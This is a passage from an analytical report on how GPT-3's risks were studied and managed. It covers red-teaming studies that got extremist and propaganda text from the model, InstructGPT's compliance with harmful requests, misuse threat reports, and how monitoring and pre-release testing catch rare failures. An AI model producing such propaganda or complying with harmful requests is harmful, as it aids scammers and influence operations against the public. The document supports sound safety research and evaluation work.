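The other two studies were much closer to red teaming, because the researchers set out to get harmful text from GPT-3. Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse studied extremism at the Middlebury Institute and had co-authored OpenAI's 2019 report on the release of GPT-2. Their centre had earlier fine-tuned GPT-2 on mass shooters' manifestos. Training took 10 to 12 hours, and the resulting model could write only in the style of a manifesto.

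In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) found that GPT-3 gave neutral and mostly correct answers to factual questions about the QAnon conspiracy theory. After they added just three slanted questions and answers to the prompt, it answered the same questions as a believer would. It could also invent forum discussions among several extremists with different views, and write in Russian when instructed in English, though with more grammatical mistakes.

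The invented discussions are perhaps the most worrying result. McGuffie and Newhouse argued that a sense of belonging to a large and active movement helps draw people further into extremism. A few extremists could use GPT-3 to fill a forum with imaginary members and make their movement look much bigger than it was.

McGuffie and Newhouse took their published examples from the first or second attempt at each prompt, so they did not search for the most alarming output. They judged the text's credibility themselves, without independent readers, scores or a blind comparison with real extremist posts, but recommended a survey to find out whether people would believe such text. They called OpenAI's safeguards strong but reported no test of them, and were more concerned about unregulated copies of GPT-3.

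Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) did put GPT-3's output in front of readers. In CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, which came out in May 2021, Ben Buchanan and colleagues treated GPT-3 as half of a team. A person wrote the prompts and selected or edited the results. They tried six tasks that are common in disinformation campaigns:

| Task | How GPT-3 did |
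|---|---|
| Write many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Very well, with little human help |
| Develop a story from a headline | Well, and more consistently after fine-tuning |
| Rewrite a news article to fit another worldview | Reasonably well, in a small study |
| Invent material for a conspiracy theory | It imitated QAnon's style easily, but the effect on followers is unknown |
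| Write divisive messages for particular groups | Credible results within minutes with human help, including stereotypes and racist language |
| Change people's opinions | Survey answers moved on two foreign policy issues |

For the last task, the researchers had GPT-3 write short arguments about sanctions on China and the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and chose which ones to show. Dunhill (2021) reported in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* that 1,171 Americans took part. Participants found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, and 70% of the time when the messages matched their existing views.

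According to CSET, the share of respondents who opposed sanctions doubled after they read five of the messages. Breaking Defense reported a smaller figure from an event where the researchers discussed their work: respondents who had read arguments against sanctions were 50% more likely to oppose them than a control group. A doubling is a 100% increase, so the two figures presumably measure different things. Either would be a large effect for five short messages. But Micah Musser, one of the researchers, said they did not know how long the effect would last, and many people probably hold no firm view on sanctions.

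The experiment also tested GPT-3 with a human editor, so it does not show what the model could do alone. That is a fair test of the threat, because a propaganda office would have editors. In one news story, GPT-3 called Donald Trump "Mayor Trump", a mistake an editor can correct in seconds. CSET's results weaken Brown and colleagues' argument that having to check every post would hold propagandists back, because a person can choose from a page of ready-made messages much faster than write them.

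In a later experiment, researchers took six English-language articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3 write articles on the same topics. American readers found GPT-3's versions nearly as persuasive as the originals, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select a favourable result afterwards.

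### What changed at OpenAI

It is hard to trace any particular change in GPT-3 or its rules to one of the four early studies, but they probably influenced what OpenAI worried about. In March 2022, OpenAI wrote that it had first designed its guidelines and misuse detection around risks that internal and external research had led it to expect, such as misleading political content. Customers misused GPT-3 in many other ways.

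OpenAI cited Middlebury's results in its launch FAQ two days after the date on McGuffie and Newhouse's paper. The launch post also said OpenAI would cut off access for uses that included radicalisation, but nothing links that rule to the study.

CSET's report led to more contact with OpenAI. CSET's *Can AI Write Disinformation* records that Girish Sastry, a policy researcher at OpenAI, joined the report's authors at a public event. In October 2021 OpenAI, CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory held a two-day workshop with 30 experts, including Newhouse and CSET's Andrew Lohn. The workshop contributed to *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a joint report by Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023). They concluded that no single measure would be enough, and that social media companies would struggle to tell whether a campaign used a language model unless developers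 helped them identify the text, as Philosopher AI's developer had done with the Reddit bot.

CSET also found that GPT-3 was best at short messages. OpenAI later decided that these might be the greater risk, but it attributed that change of mind to its own pilot of long-form writing, not to CSET. OpenAI banned generators of tweets and Instagram posts three months before CSET published its report, so the report cannot have prompted the ban, though OpenAI may have seen early results.

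Other developers also used *RealToxicityPrompts*, including Google, whose researchers tested a large language model with it in *GLaM* (2021). OpenAI wrote that it had actively used academic benchmarks, so of the four studies, this one is the most likely to have entered its routine testing. But OpenAI also complained that existing benchmarks often missed the risks it saw in practice. Some were too narrow, such as those that measured only gender bias in occupations, and others lumped everything together as "toxicity". OpenAI therefore developed its own measures.

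The anti-Muslim bias that Abid and colleagues measured was weaker in a later version of GPT-3. In *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, Hemmatian and Varshney (2022) repeated the test on OpenAI's Instruct models and found few violent continuations and only a very weak bias. OpenAI had fine-tuned these models to follow instructions and produce less harmful text. It described the work as research on long-term alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, so there is little reason to credit the bias study with the improvement.

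The improvement also depended on the prompt, so a developer who tested only the original wording would have thought the problem nearly solved. When Hemmatian and Varshney replaced the names of the religions with common Muslim, Christian and Hindu names, violent continuations increased sharply and a stronger bias against Muslims appeared. A follow-up, *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, reported a bias many times stronger in ChatGPT, regardless of the prompt's wording.

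Researchers still find the bias in current systems. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) tested six leading models with 1,200 prompts, some of which asked for simulated decisions about loans, hiring, refugee claims and content moderation. Given identical evidence, the models' decisions differed by 9 to 22 percentage points between Muslim and comparable non-Muslim cases. Instructions meant to reduce the bias worked on simple text completion but left most of the gap in these decisions.

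### What researchers could not study

An account let researchers send text to GPT-3 and examine its output, but critics thought this was too little access. BigScience, a project organised by the AI company Hugging Face, complained that outsiders could not answer many questions about bias and limitations because they had no access to the training data or intermediate versions of models like GPT-3.

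Shevlane thinks the API served research better than its critics acknowledged. Academics used it to study GPT-3's mathematical ability, its truthfulness and why some prompts work better than others. Users also found abilities that OpenAI had missed. According to Cameron, OpenAI's researchers had tried to get GPT-3 to write software, but outsiders later got much better code from it with better prompts. So in its own testing, OpenAI had underestimated GPT-3 at coding, the ability that reportedly alarmed some of the company's safety staff.

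But Shevlane also identifies five ways in which the API gave researchers less than an open model would:

- Quotas restricted how much they could do. An academic called Frankie described a student who had to ration experiments on the largest model until the monthly quota reset.
- They could not inspect the weights or the activations, which are the values inside the model as it processes a text. Connor Leahy of EleutherAI found that the second-to-last layer of the group's own models held the most information about meaning, which nobody could have checked through the API.
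- They could eventually fine-tune GPT-3, but could not alter chosen parts of it to see what those parts did.
- They could not search the training data, so they could not tell whether an impressive answer was new or copied from a web page.
- They could not compare versions from different stages of training to see when an ability or a bias appeared.

Gehman and colleagues tested several ways of reducing toxicity on GPT-2, whose weights anyone could download, rather than on GPT-3. Further training on non-toxic text cut the share of harmless prompts that led to toxic output from 48% to 23%, while blocking a list of offensive words cut it only to 43%. Another method adjusted the model's internal state as it generated text, which the API did not allow. Outsiders could measure GPT-3's toxicity but had fewer ways to try to reduce it.

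Robin, the OpenAI employee, told Shevlane that the loss was smaller than it seemed, because researchers who study how models work internally still had plenty to learn from small ones. That was a fair point in 2021, though it would not help someone studying a behaviour that only large models show. Shevlane does not regard most of these limits as inherent to an API. OpenAI could, for instance, have let researchers search the training data without downloading it, or offered them versions of GPT-3 from different points in its training. The quotas were harder to remove because they also guarded against misuse and copying.

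Shevlane also argues that OpenAI missed a chance to let people study how customers were using GPT-3. Most researchers who studied its risks started from the fact that it produces text, then asked what harm text can do. All four early studies took this approach, so they show what GPT-3 would write when a researcher prompted it, but not how often customers ran into the same problems or whether anyone was harmed.

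Shevlane suggests starting from the applications instead. OpenAI knew what developers were building but published only selected examples. It could have grouped the applications by type and published each type's share of traffic. In Shevlane's hypothetical example, if 60% of use had been for customer relations, researchers could have studied how GPT-3 affected customers and call-centre staff. Some developers used the model to sort search results. The obvious risk there is that it places an important result too low, which a test for toxic text would not detect.

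This is a good criticism, and OpenAI could have addressed much of it without sharing anyone's writing. The leak of AI Dungeon stories shows why giving outsiders the text would have been risky. Counts of applications and traffic by type would have been far less risky, though some customers might have considered even those commercially sensitive. In a call for research on the economic effects of its models, OpenAI said it hoped "down the line" to connect researchers with customers building products. It also offered API credits and possible invitations to red-teaming exercises.

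### Research access in 2025 and 2026

The Researcher Access Program succeeded the academic programme. OpenAI reopened it in February 2025 after making changes, and offers up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months. It reviews applications four times a year and especially wants to support early-stage researchers with little funding. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* requires applicants to belong to a university, another research organisation or a non-profit that does research. The company still asks applicants what sorts of red-teaming approaches they could develop, in almost the same words as its earlier policy.

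A thousand dollars does not cover much of a large study. Running all the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* through one model can produce up to 50 million tokens, which would have cost about $3,000 at the early price of the largest GPT-3 model. The original programme sometimes gave researchers much more. Cameron recalled that one academic group became OpenAI's third-biggest customer for a couple of weeks without paying anything, and that staff had an awkward conversation with the group about the cost.

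Credits work only on models that are already public. OpenAI now invites experts separately to test models before release. Its usage policies still apply to safety researchers. A researcher testing whether a model will write extremist text has to ask it for some, and OpenAI's monitoring may not be able to tell the researcher from an extremist. The FAQ advises researchers who think their work got them banned to appeal. Anyone repeating McGuffie and Newhouse's study today would be wise to contact OpenAI first.

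OpenAI is more generous to scientists who use its models for their research than to those who study the models themselves. In 2026 it announced ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which will give 100,000 people at selected institutions free access to its leading models through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. The programme is for work in science, mathematics and engineering. Under OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, vetted institutions can get a version with fewer restrictions, because the standard safeguards hinder some legitimate biology research.

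## What OpenAI reported in March 2022

On 3 March 2022 OpenAI published a blog post on what it had learned from almost 21 months of running the API. Its eight authors included Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, and Steven Adler of the product safety team. They reported that the misuse of language models had differed from what OpenAI feared most, and that existing safety tests missed risks the company saw in practice. They also argued that safety research could make models more useful to customers.

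The post contains very little data. OpenAI published good evidence elsewhere for some of its claims about tests and usefulness, but readers had to take its account of misuse largely on trust.

### Expected and observed misuse

OpenAI had first aimed its rules and detection tools at the misuse it expected, including political propaganda and malware generated by Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained to write computer code.

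By March 2022 OpenAI had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. It had not anticipated some of these purposes, and had expected others to be less common. Its two examples were spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

Brown and colleagues had already listed spam as a possible misuse in the GPT-3 paper, so OpenAI had presumably underestimated how much of it there would be. The racist role-play is more interesting because Brown and colleagues had analyzed misuse by asking what attackers stand to gain. That approach works well for con artists and propagandists but less well for someone who wants to read something vile in private. Many of the AI Dungeon stories that alarmed OpenAI were also private.

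The forecast about malware also looked too pessimistic at first. In a podcast interview that August, SuperDataScience's *SDS 597* (2022), Brundage said that OpenAI had investigated malicious code and that it didn't seem to be a huge deal at Codex's level of ability. Brundage was more concerned about careless programmers trusting buggy or insecure code because a model had written it.

### What "hundreds of actors" leaves out

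OpenAI did not define "actor", so it is hard to say whether hundreds of actors is a lot. Tens of thousands of developers were using the API by March 2021. If OpenAI stopped 300 developers out of 30,000, one in a hundred was misusing GPT-3. If the 300 were end users, they would be a tiny fraction of all users, since AI Dungeon alone had attracted more than a million players.

The figure is also not broken down by date. OpenAI had ended its waitlist three and a half months before the post, and monthly figures might have shown whether misuse rose once anyone in a supported country could sign up. OpenAI did not estimate how much misuse it failed to detect, so the cases it counted could be nearly all of the misuse or a small fraction of it.

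Most importantly, OpenAI did not break down the cases by type, so readers cannot tell how many influence operations it stopped, if any, or how common medical spam was.

Even a breakdown of misuse by type could mislead, because OpenAI would find more of the types it had built tools to detect. Suppose 100 customers use GPT-3 for political propaganda and another 100 use it for medical spam. If a classifier for political content flags 80 of the propagandists, while staff happen to notice ten of the spammers, OpenAI's records would list eight times as many propagandists as spammers, although the two were equally common.

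This bias should have made political misuse look more common than it was. OpenAI found a great deal of other misuse anyway, which is a good reason to believe that its forecast was too narrow. But there are also reasons why it might have seen too little propaganda:

- OpenAI adapted its detection to the cases it came across. Once staff had noticed a kind of misuse and learned to look for it, they would find more of it.
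- Racist role-play is usually obvious from the text, whereas propaganda may look as harmless as Liam Porr's blog posts.
- OpenAI's own controls kept many propagandists out. It refused political applications and generators of tweets, did not serve Russia or China, and had a waitlist for most of the period.

The last point is to OpenAI's credit, but it means the API showed how people misused GPT-3 under fairly strict supervision. Propagandists might have used an unrestricted model much more. The post supports the claim that misuse was more varied than OpenAI had forecast, but not the stronger claim, which OpenAI did not quite make, that influence operations were rare.

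### The complaint about benchmarks

Besides complaining that some academic benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, were too narrow and others too broad, OpenAI listed five more faults:

- They ignored the context in which people used a model. A violent passage may be fine in a thriller and wrong in a homework helper.
- Some used multiple-choice questions, which don't test what a model writes.
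- Their prompts differed in style from those of real users.
- They didn't check whether a model obeyed a safety instruction in its prompt, such as one telling it not to give medical advice.
- They left out kinds of text that OpenAI had found to go along with misuse, such as erotica.

These complaints are specific, and most are easy to check. *RealToxicityPrompts*, for instance, consists of half-sentences from web pages, which are not much like a customer's instructions. AI Dungeon probably partly influenced the point about erotica, although OpenAI didn't mention the game.

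The post gives no example of a model that did well on a benchmark and then caused trouble for customers. The best evidence for the complaint came five months later, when Markov and colleagues reported poor results with a content filter trained only on public data.

OpenAI used its own toxicity measures and classifiers to improve its training data, but acknowledged that filtering can introduce new biases and that reading and labeling toxic text can harm the labelers' mental health.

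### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI's main example of safety and usefulness going together was InstructGPT, a family of GPT-3 models that it had trained to follow instructions and made the default on its API that January. The original GPT-3 only continued text, so it might respond to a question by writing more questions. When researchers asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options. InstructGPT explained the list, although not quite correctly.

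Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained the models in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which gives any response a score.
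3. The language model responded to 31,000 prompts, and the researchers adjusted its parameters to raise the reward model's scores. A penalty stopped it from drifting too far from the version produced in step 1.

The reward model turns rankings into scores by treating each ranking as a set of comparisons between two responses. If response A scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and response B scores *r*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). That chance is 73% if A scores one point higher than B, and 88% if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

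The training in steps 1 and 3 took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

Most of the prompts used to train InstructGPT came from API customers who had tried an earlier version in the Playground, where a notice told them that OpenAI might train on their data. The researchers took no more than 200 prompts from any one user and none from live applications. Contractors wrote some of the other prompts, partly based on the uses people had described when they applied for the API waitlist.

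Ouyang and colleagues also published a breakdown of what customers asked for. Generating text made up 45.6% of the prompts, answering open questions 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2% and chat 8.4%. This is close to what Shevlane wanted OpenAI to share with researchers, though it covers experiments in the Playground and not the applications that reached the public.

### What customers gained, and what happened to safety

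Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples. They even preferred the output of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large. On tasks that required using only a given text, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

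That is strong evidence of an improvement, and contractors who had not worked on the training data had similar preferences. But the contractors were judging what other people had wanted from a prompt. The customers were not a cross-section of the public, since the waitlist had started with OpenAI employees and favoured people in their networks. OpenAI wrote in its March post that developers "overwhelmingly prefer" InstructGPT, but gave no usage figures.

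The paper also supports OpenAI's complaint about benchmarks. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and compared the results with InstructGPT. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Public collections tend to contain tasks that are easy to mark automatically, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' use of the API. This shows that public data was a poor guide to what customers found useful, which is slightly different from what was safe.

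The results on safety itself were much less impressive:

| What the researchers tested | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Toxicity, when told to be respectful | About 25% fewer toxic outputs |
| Toxicity, with no such instruction | About the same |
| Toxicity, when asked for toxic text | Much more toxic |
| Bias, on two public datasets | No significant improvement |
| Sexual, violent or abusive text in response to customers' prompts | No significant improvement, and rare in both |

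InstructGPT was better at doing what people asked, even when they asked for something harmful. During training, the contractors had put helpfulness to the user first, even if a request was potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues described the models' compliance with harmful requests as perhaps their greatest limitation. They suggested having people search for a model's worst behaviour and adding the results to its training data.

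When OpenAI made InstructGPT the default, it acknowledged in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that the models might be "more susceptible to misuse" and that getting them to refuse reliably was an open research problem. OpenAI left this out of its March post, even though the post was about misuse.

The omission limits OpenAI's argument, because safety and usefulness go together only when the customer wants a safe result. A company that runs a customer-service bot doesn't want it to insult people or invent a refund policy, so a more obedient model is both safer and worth more. But a more obedient model is also more useful to a customer who wants spam or a racist fantasy, which makes it more dangerous to everyone else.

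OpenAI acknowledged other exceptions. It said that more powerful models may take longer to test, which delays profits, and that fully automated copywriting may benefit the people who sell it while worsening the information people encounter. It promised to keep investing in safety where safety and commercial interests conflicted.

### What OpenAI admitted

OpenAI admitted that when it first worked on GPT-3, it saw the model as an internal research project and filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. This fits the API's origins as an internal tool and helps explain why GPT-3 so readily produced toxic text from harmless prompts. It also gives some support to Latitude's claim that AI Dungeon's problems came partly from OpenAI's base model.

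Once a model has learned from toxic text, a company can retrain it or try to catch its toxic output. The filters, reviews and monitoring of 2020 were partly an attempt to make up for the early decision to train GPT-3 on such text. Brundage told SuperDataScience that OpenAI had since filtered hateful text more aggressively, and argued that safety is hard to "bolt on" at the end. OpenAI didn't publish how much toxic text GPT-3 had learned from, so outsiders can't judge how much earlier filtering would have helped.

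OpenAI also admitted that it had taken longer to deal with some misuse when it had no clear policy. It gave no examples, but AI Dungeon is an obvious candidate. It also said it had got better at revising its policies, which is plausible but impossible to check without knowing how long it took to respond to particular cases.

Despite these failures, OpenAI believed its approach had let it "measure and reduce" harms compared with a more hands-off one. It could certainly measure more than a company that published its model and could not see how people used it. It is harder to say whether the approach reduced harm, because OpenAI offered no comparison and conceded that its internal studies of the models' social effects had "often raised more questions than answers".

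### The missing statistics

OpenAI wrote in the post that it was "actively exploring opportunities to share statistics on safety incidents this year". It does not appear to have published any such statistics about the API in 2022.

The closest figures came from Markov and colleagues' paper in August 2022, which gave the share of sampled prompts that involved self-harm or hateful threats. But these figures count pieces of text, some of which may have been innocent, and they don't show how many people OpenAI stopped or what those people were trying to do.

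OpenAI was exploring the idea and had not promised to carry it out, and it may have had good reasons to hold back, such as protecting its customers' privacy or not helping people evade detection. But it could still have answered most of the objections to "hundreds of actors" with a simple table of cases by type and quarter, which would not have identified anybody. In 2025 it showed that it can publish rates, when it released figures on signs of suicidal thoughts and psychosis among ChatGPT users.

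### Threat reports from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began publishing regular reports on misuse in February 2024, almost two years after the post, and wrote them mainly as case studies. By then it also had ChatGPT, which anyone could use without describing a project or waiting for approval.

Some reports concerned only propaganda, such as the early one covered in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Others covered several kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) presented ten cases, including a scam from Cambodia, comment spam from the Philippines, deceptive job schemes, cyber threats and influence operations.

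OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes individual cases in far more detail than the 2022 post. In one case, a network in Cambodia ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. It advertised on social media to men interested in golf and yachts, and an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist directed them to Telegram. Staff there used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men to pay for a series of "missions". They also had ChatGPT draft daily reports estimating how much each victim could still pay.

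One of the accounts behind this scam belonged to an API customer. In 2020, a reviewer would probably have rejected a flirtatious chatbot if the scammers had described it honestly. By 2026, OpenAI had to detect the scammers from their activity.

But the reports still don't provide the statistics that OpenAI was exploring in 2022. In February 2026, OpenAI typically wrote that it had banned a "cluster" or "set" of accounts, without saying how many accounts that was. It chooses which cases to publish, so a drop from ten cases in one report to seven in the next doesn't mean that misuse fell. The case studies don't give a rate of misuse per user, and they can't be used to work out how many networks OpenAI missed.

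OpenAI's own figures would also cover less of the problem now than they would have in 2022. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that offenders increasingly used several companies' models. In one case from the February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user came back for help polishing a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

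### Influence operations after ChatGPT

The threat reports do show that OpenAI was right in 2020 to expect propagandists to use language models. Reports in 2026 described many such cases. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably from China, that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described Russian accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" in Israel.

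OpenAI rates many of these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it. A Category 2 campaign is active on several platforms, with little sign that real people picked it up. A Category 3 campaign has reached several communities on several platforms, and a Category 4 campaign has reached mainstream media. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed two campaigns, including the first Category 5 campaign OpenAI had disrupted.

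| Operation | Reported | What its operators did | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish Food | February 2026 | Generated posts and comments for a Russian network | Top of 3 |
| Trolling Stone | February 2026 | Defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Low 4 |
| No Bell | February 2026 | Placed pro-Russian articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Bogus Bylines | October 2026 | Placed articles by invented journalists for an Iranian campaign | 4 |
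| Dark Clark | October 2026 | Ran a front think tank in Latin America for a Russian campaign | 5 |

These are the more successful cases. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reported that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks are rated above a 1 or 2. Even a high rating doesn't mean a campaign changed anyone's mind. Trolling Stone was rated 4 because Argentinian news sites ran some of its articles, but its Facebook posts typically attracted fewer than ten reactions. The Iranian campaign placed almost 100 articles, but they often drew few comments.

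It is also hard to tell how much the AI contributed. The Russian operators of Dark Clark spread a fake recording in which a water-company employee claimed that the Bolivian government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. But according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with its models. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that much of the think tank's published work came from local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians.

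Fish Food provides a small natural experiment. Its main user generated seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. Six tweets are a small sample, and their wording differed, but the result suggests that an audience matters more to a propagandist than a language model does.

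These cases also complicate OpenAI's view in 2022 that short content might be the greater risk. No Bell and the Iranian campaign had most of their success with articles. So did a Chinese campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), which got long anti-American pieces into mainstream Latin American news outlets. OpenAI had worried about this kind of misuse in 2020. However, the Breakout Scale favours articles, because they can get a campaign into the news media, which one-line comments rarely do.

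Influence operations therefore mattered more than a reader of the 2022 post might have expected, but there is no good way to tell whether they matter more than spam or fraud. OpenAI has a scale for propaganda but none for scams, and it wrote in February 2026 that its evidence was too fragmentary to reliably compare even one scam with another. The Cambodian scammers' own messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. If that is true, they probably did more harm than most of the propaganda campaigns OpenAI has exposed.

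## Live use compared with adversarial testing before release

OpenAI launched GPT-3 with no organised adversarial test on record, then learned about misuse from its customers. One could defend this by arguing that a supervised service serves the same purpose as a red team, because real users find the problems and the company can stop them. This argument has some merit, since OpenAI had much finer control over GPT-3 than over GPT-2, and testers would probably not have predicted everything the company learned from live use.

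### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) makes the fullest case for services like the API in *Structured Access*. Structured access lets people use a model at arm's length, under rules the developer can enforce and change. Use controls determine who can use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from bypassing those rules by retraining or copying the model. Shevlane compares this to laboratories that print DNA for customers and have to screen each order in case someone is making a bioweapon.

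Rules like these can separate harmful from harmless uses of the same model, which a developer cannot do by publishing only part of it. Microsoft's researchers worried about offensive replies from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they released the model without the code that generates text from it. Users needed substitute code to do anything with DialoGPT, and once they had it, they had the whole chatbot, including its offensive replies. With GPT-3, OpenAI could let one customer extract keywords from documents and refuse another who wanted to send spam.

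A developer can narrow the model's use further through the prompt. Shevlane gives the example of a mathematics chatbot whose prompt contains two mathematical questions with correct answers, then a question about a US presidential candidate with a polite refusal, and then the user's own question. GPT-3 should continue the pattern and refuse anything that isn't mathematics. OpenAI's automatic checks could confirm that the developer kept using this prompt, but testing the restriction still requires someone to try to get the chatbot to break it, and a customer who succeeds has little reason to report it.

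Finer control also seems to have broadened OpenAI's view of the risks. With GPT-2, it had mostly discussed fake text spreading online. Its GPT-3 guidelines also covered medical diagnosis, sorting tweets by political sentiment and extracting personal information from data. Shevlane suggests that companies discuss risks in about as much detail as they can act on. He acknowledges, though, that GPT-3 was more capable and that OpenAI had more time to think.

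Structured access gives a company ways to respond to a problem once someone has found it. It does not replace testing, because Shevlane counts the design of the model itself as a use control.

### The Collingridge dilemma and iterative deployment

In 1980 David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, it may be too well established to change. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, describes two broad responses. Developers can try harder to predict the effects, or they can introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust. Red teaming before release is a form of prediction, and the API was a form of gradual introduction.

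Shevlane argues that the API eased both halves of the dilemma, because OpenAI could see what people were doing with GPT-3 and could withdraw access, since users had no copy of the model. The staged release of GPT-2 was weaker on both counts. OpenAI couldn't take back any version it had published, and watching people use a small model reveals little about dangers that only a larger one poses.

However, the API improved OpenAI's control over GPT-3 more than its knowledge of the model's effects. OpenAI could see which applications existed and what text they produced, but not how that text affected people who read it elsewhere. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* similarly argues that audits may be unable to detect some effects before deployment, and that those effects may be hard to trace to a particular system afterwards.

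Sam Altman argued for learning from use at a technology summit in July 2021. He did not think a company could build a very powerful AI "in a vacuum", satisfy itself that the system was totally safe and then launch it. Shevlane quotes him as saying that "safe AI systems require iterative deployment", always under control and with the ability to pull a system back. Robin, the OpenAI employee, also saw no clear way to predict every problem in advance.

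Altman was right that nobody can find every problem before release, but this doesn't justify less testing beforehand; it is a reason to keep looking after launch. A company can do both, for example by spending two months attacking its own model and then releasing it to a few customers. By March 2022 OpenAI was describing its approach in roughly those terms, listing risk analysis and red teaming tools before deployment, along with small first releases, pilots and reviews of past incidents.

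### What each method can find

The two methods find different things, and at different people's expense:

| Question | Controlled live use | Adversarial testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | Customers and end users, who may hide what they find | Staff or outside experts, who report what they find |
| What gets covered? | Whatever people really do, most of it ordinary | Whatever testers think of, including rare and severe failures |
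| Who bears the harm? | Users and people who never chose to take part | Mostly testers who agreed to the work |
| When does a finding arrive? | After the misuse, if anyone notices | Before customers depend on the model |
| Can the company act on it? | Yes, but it may have to disrupt customers | Yes, if it is willing to delay or change the launch |

Red teamers report the attacks they find, but a con artist who discovers a prompt that reliably produces convincing scams will want to keep it quiet. Live use produces many more attacks than red teaming but far fewer reports of them, so OpenAI has to reconstruct the unreported ones from API traffic.

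Live use is better than adversarial testing at showing how common each kind of misuse is. A red team can establish that GPT-3 will write adverts for dubious medicines, but not that a surprising number of customers will ask for them. Live use also brings in users whose interests testers may not share.

A small red team could probably have found several of GPT-3's faults before launch, including toxic output, bias against Muslims and graphic sexual content.

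OpenAI might not have been able to fix every problem found in adversarial testing before release. Once the model was trained, removing toxic text from the training data and retraining would have been very expensive. Early findings could still have led to better filters, or to stricter terms for an open-ended game, before anyone had built a business on GPT-3.

### A one-in-a-million failure

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of method matters for rare failures. Its only real figure is the 4.5 billion words a day that OpenAI reported in March 2021, and the other numbers are illustrative.

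If the average output is 100 words long, GPT-3's 4.5 billion words a day amount to 45 million outputs. A dangerous failure that occurs once in a million outputs would then happen about 45 times a day.

Suppose a failure occurs on average once in a million ordinary prompts. Testers who try 10,000 such prompts before launch have about a 1% chance of seeing it, and they would need roughly three million for a 95% chance. But if they have a good idea of what to look for, and their prompts are 1,000 times more likely to cause the failure, they should see it about ten times in 10,000 attempts. The chance of missing it completely is then about 1 in 22,000.

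That advantage depends entirely on testers looking in the right place. If nobody suspects the problem, they are back to about 1%.

Monitoring has a different weakness, because false alarms can far outnumber the real cases it catches. If a classifier caught 90% of the dangerous outputs and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would catch about 40 real cases a day and raise about 450,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 11,000 would be real. If a person needed a minute to check each flag, OpenAI would need about 940 people working eight-hour days. For even half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million harmless outputs.

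OpenAI could do better than this by grouping flags by account. That might expose one user who caused all 40 failures, but it probably wouldn't help if 40 different users caused one each. The failure is almost certain to happen in live use, but OpenAI may not notice it.

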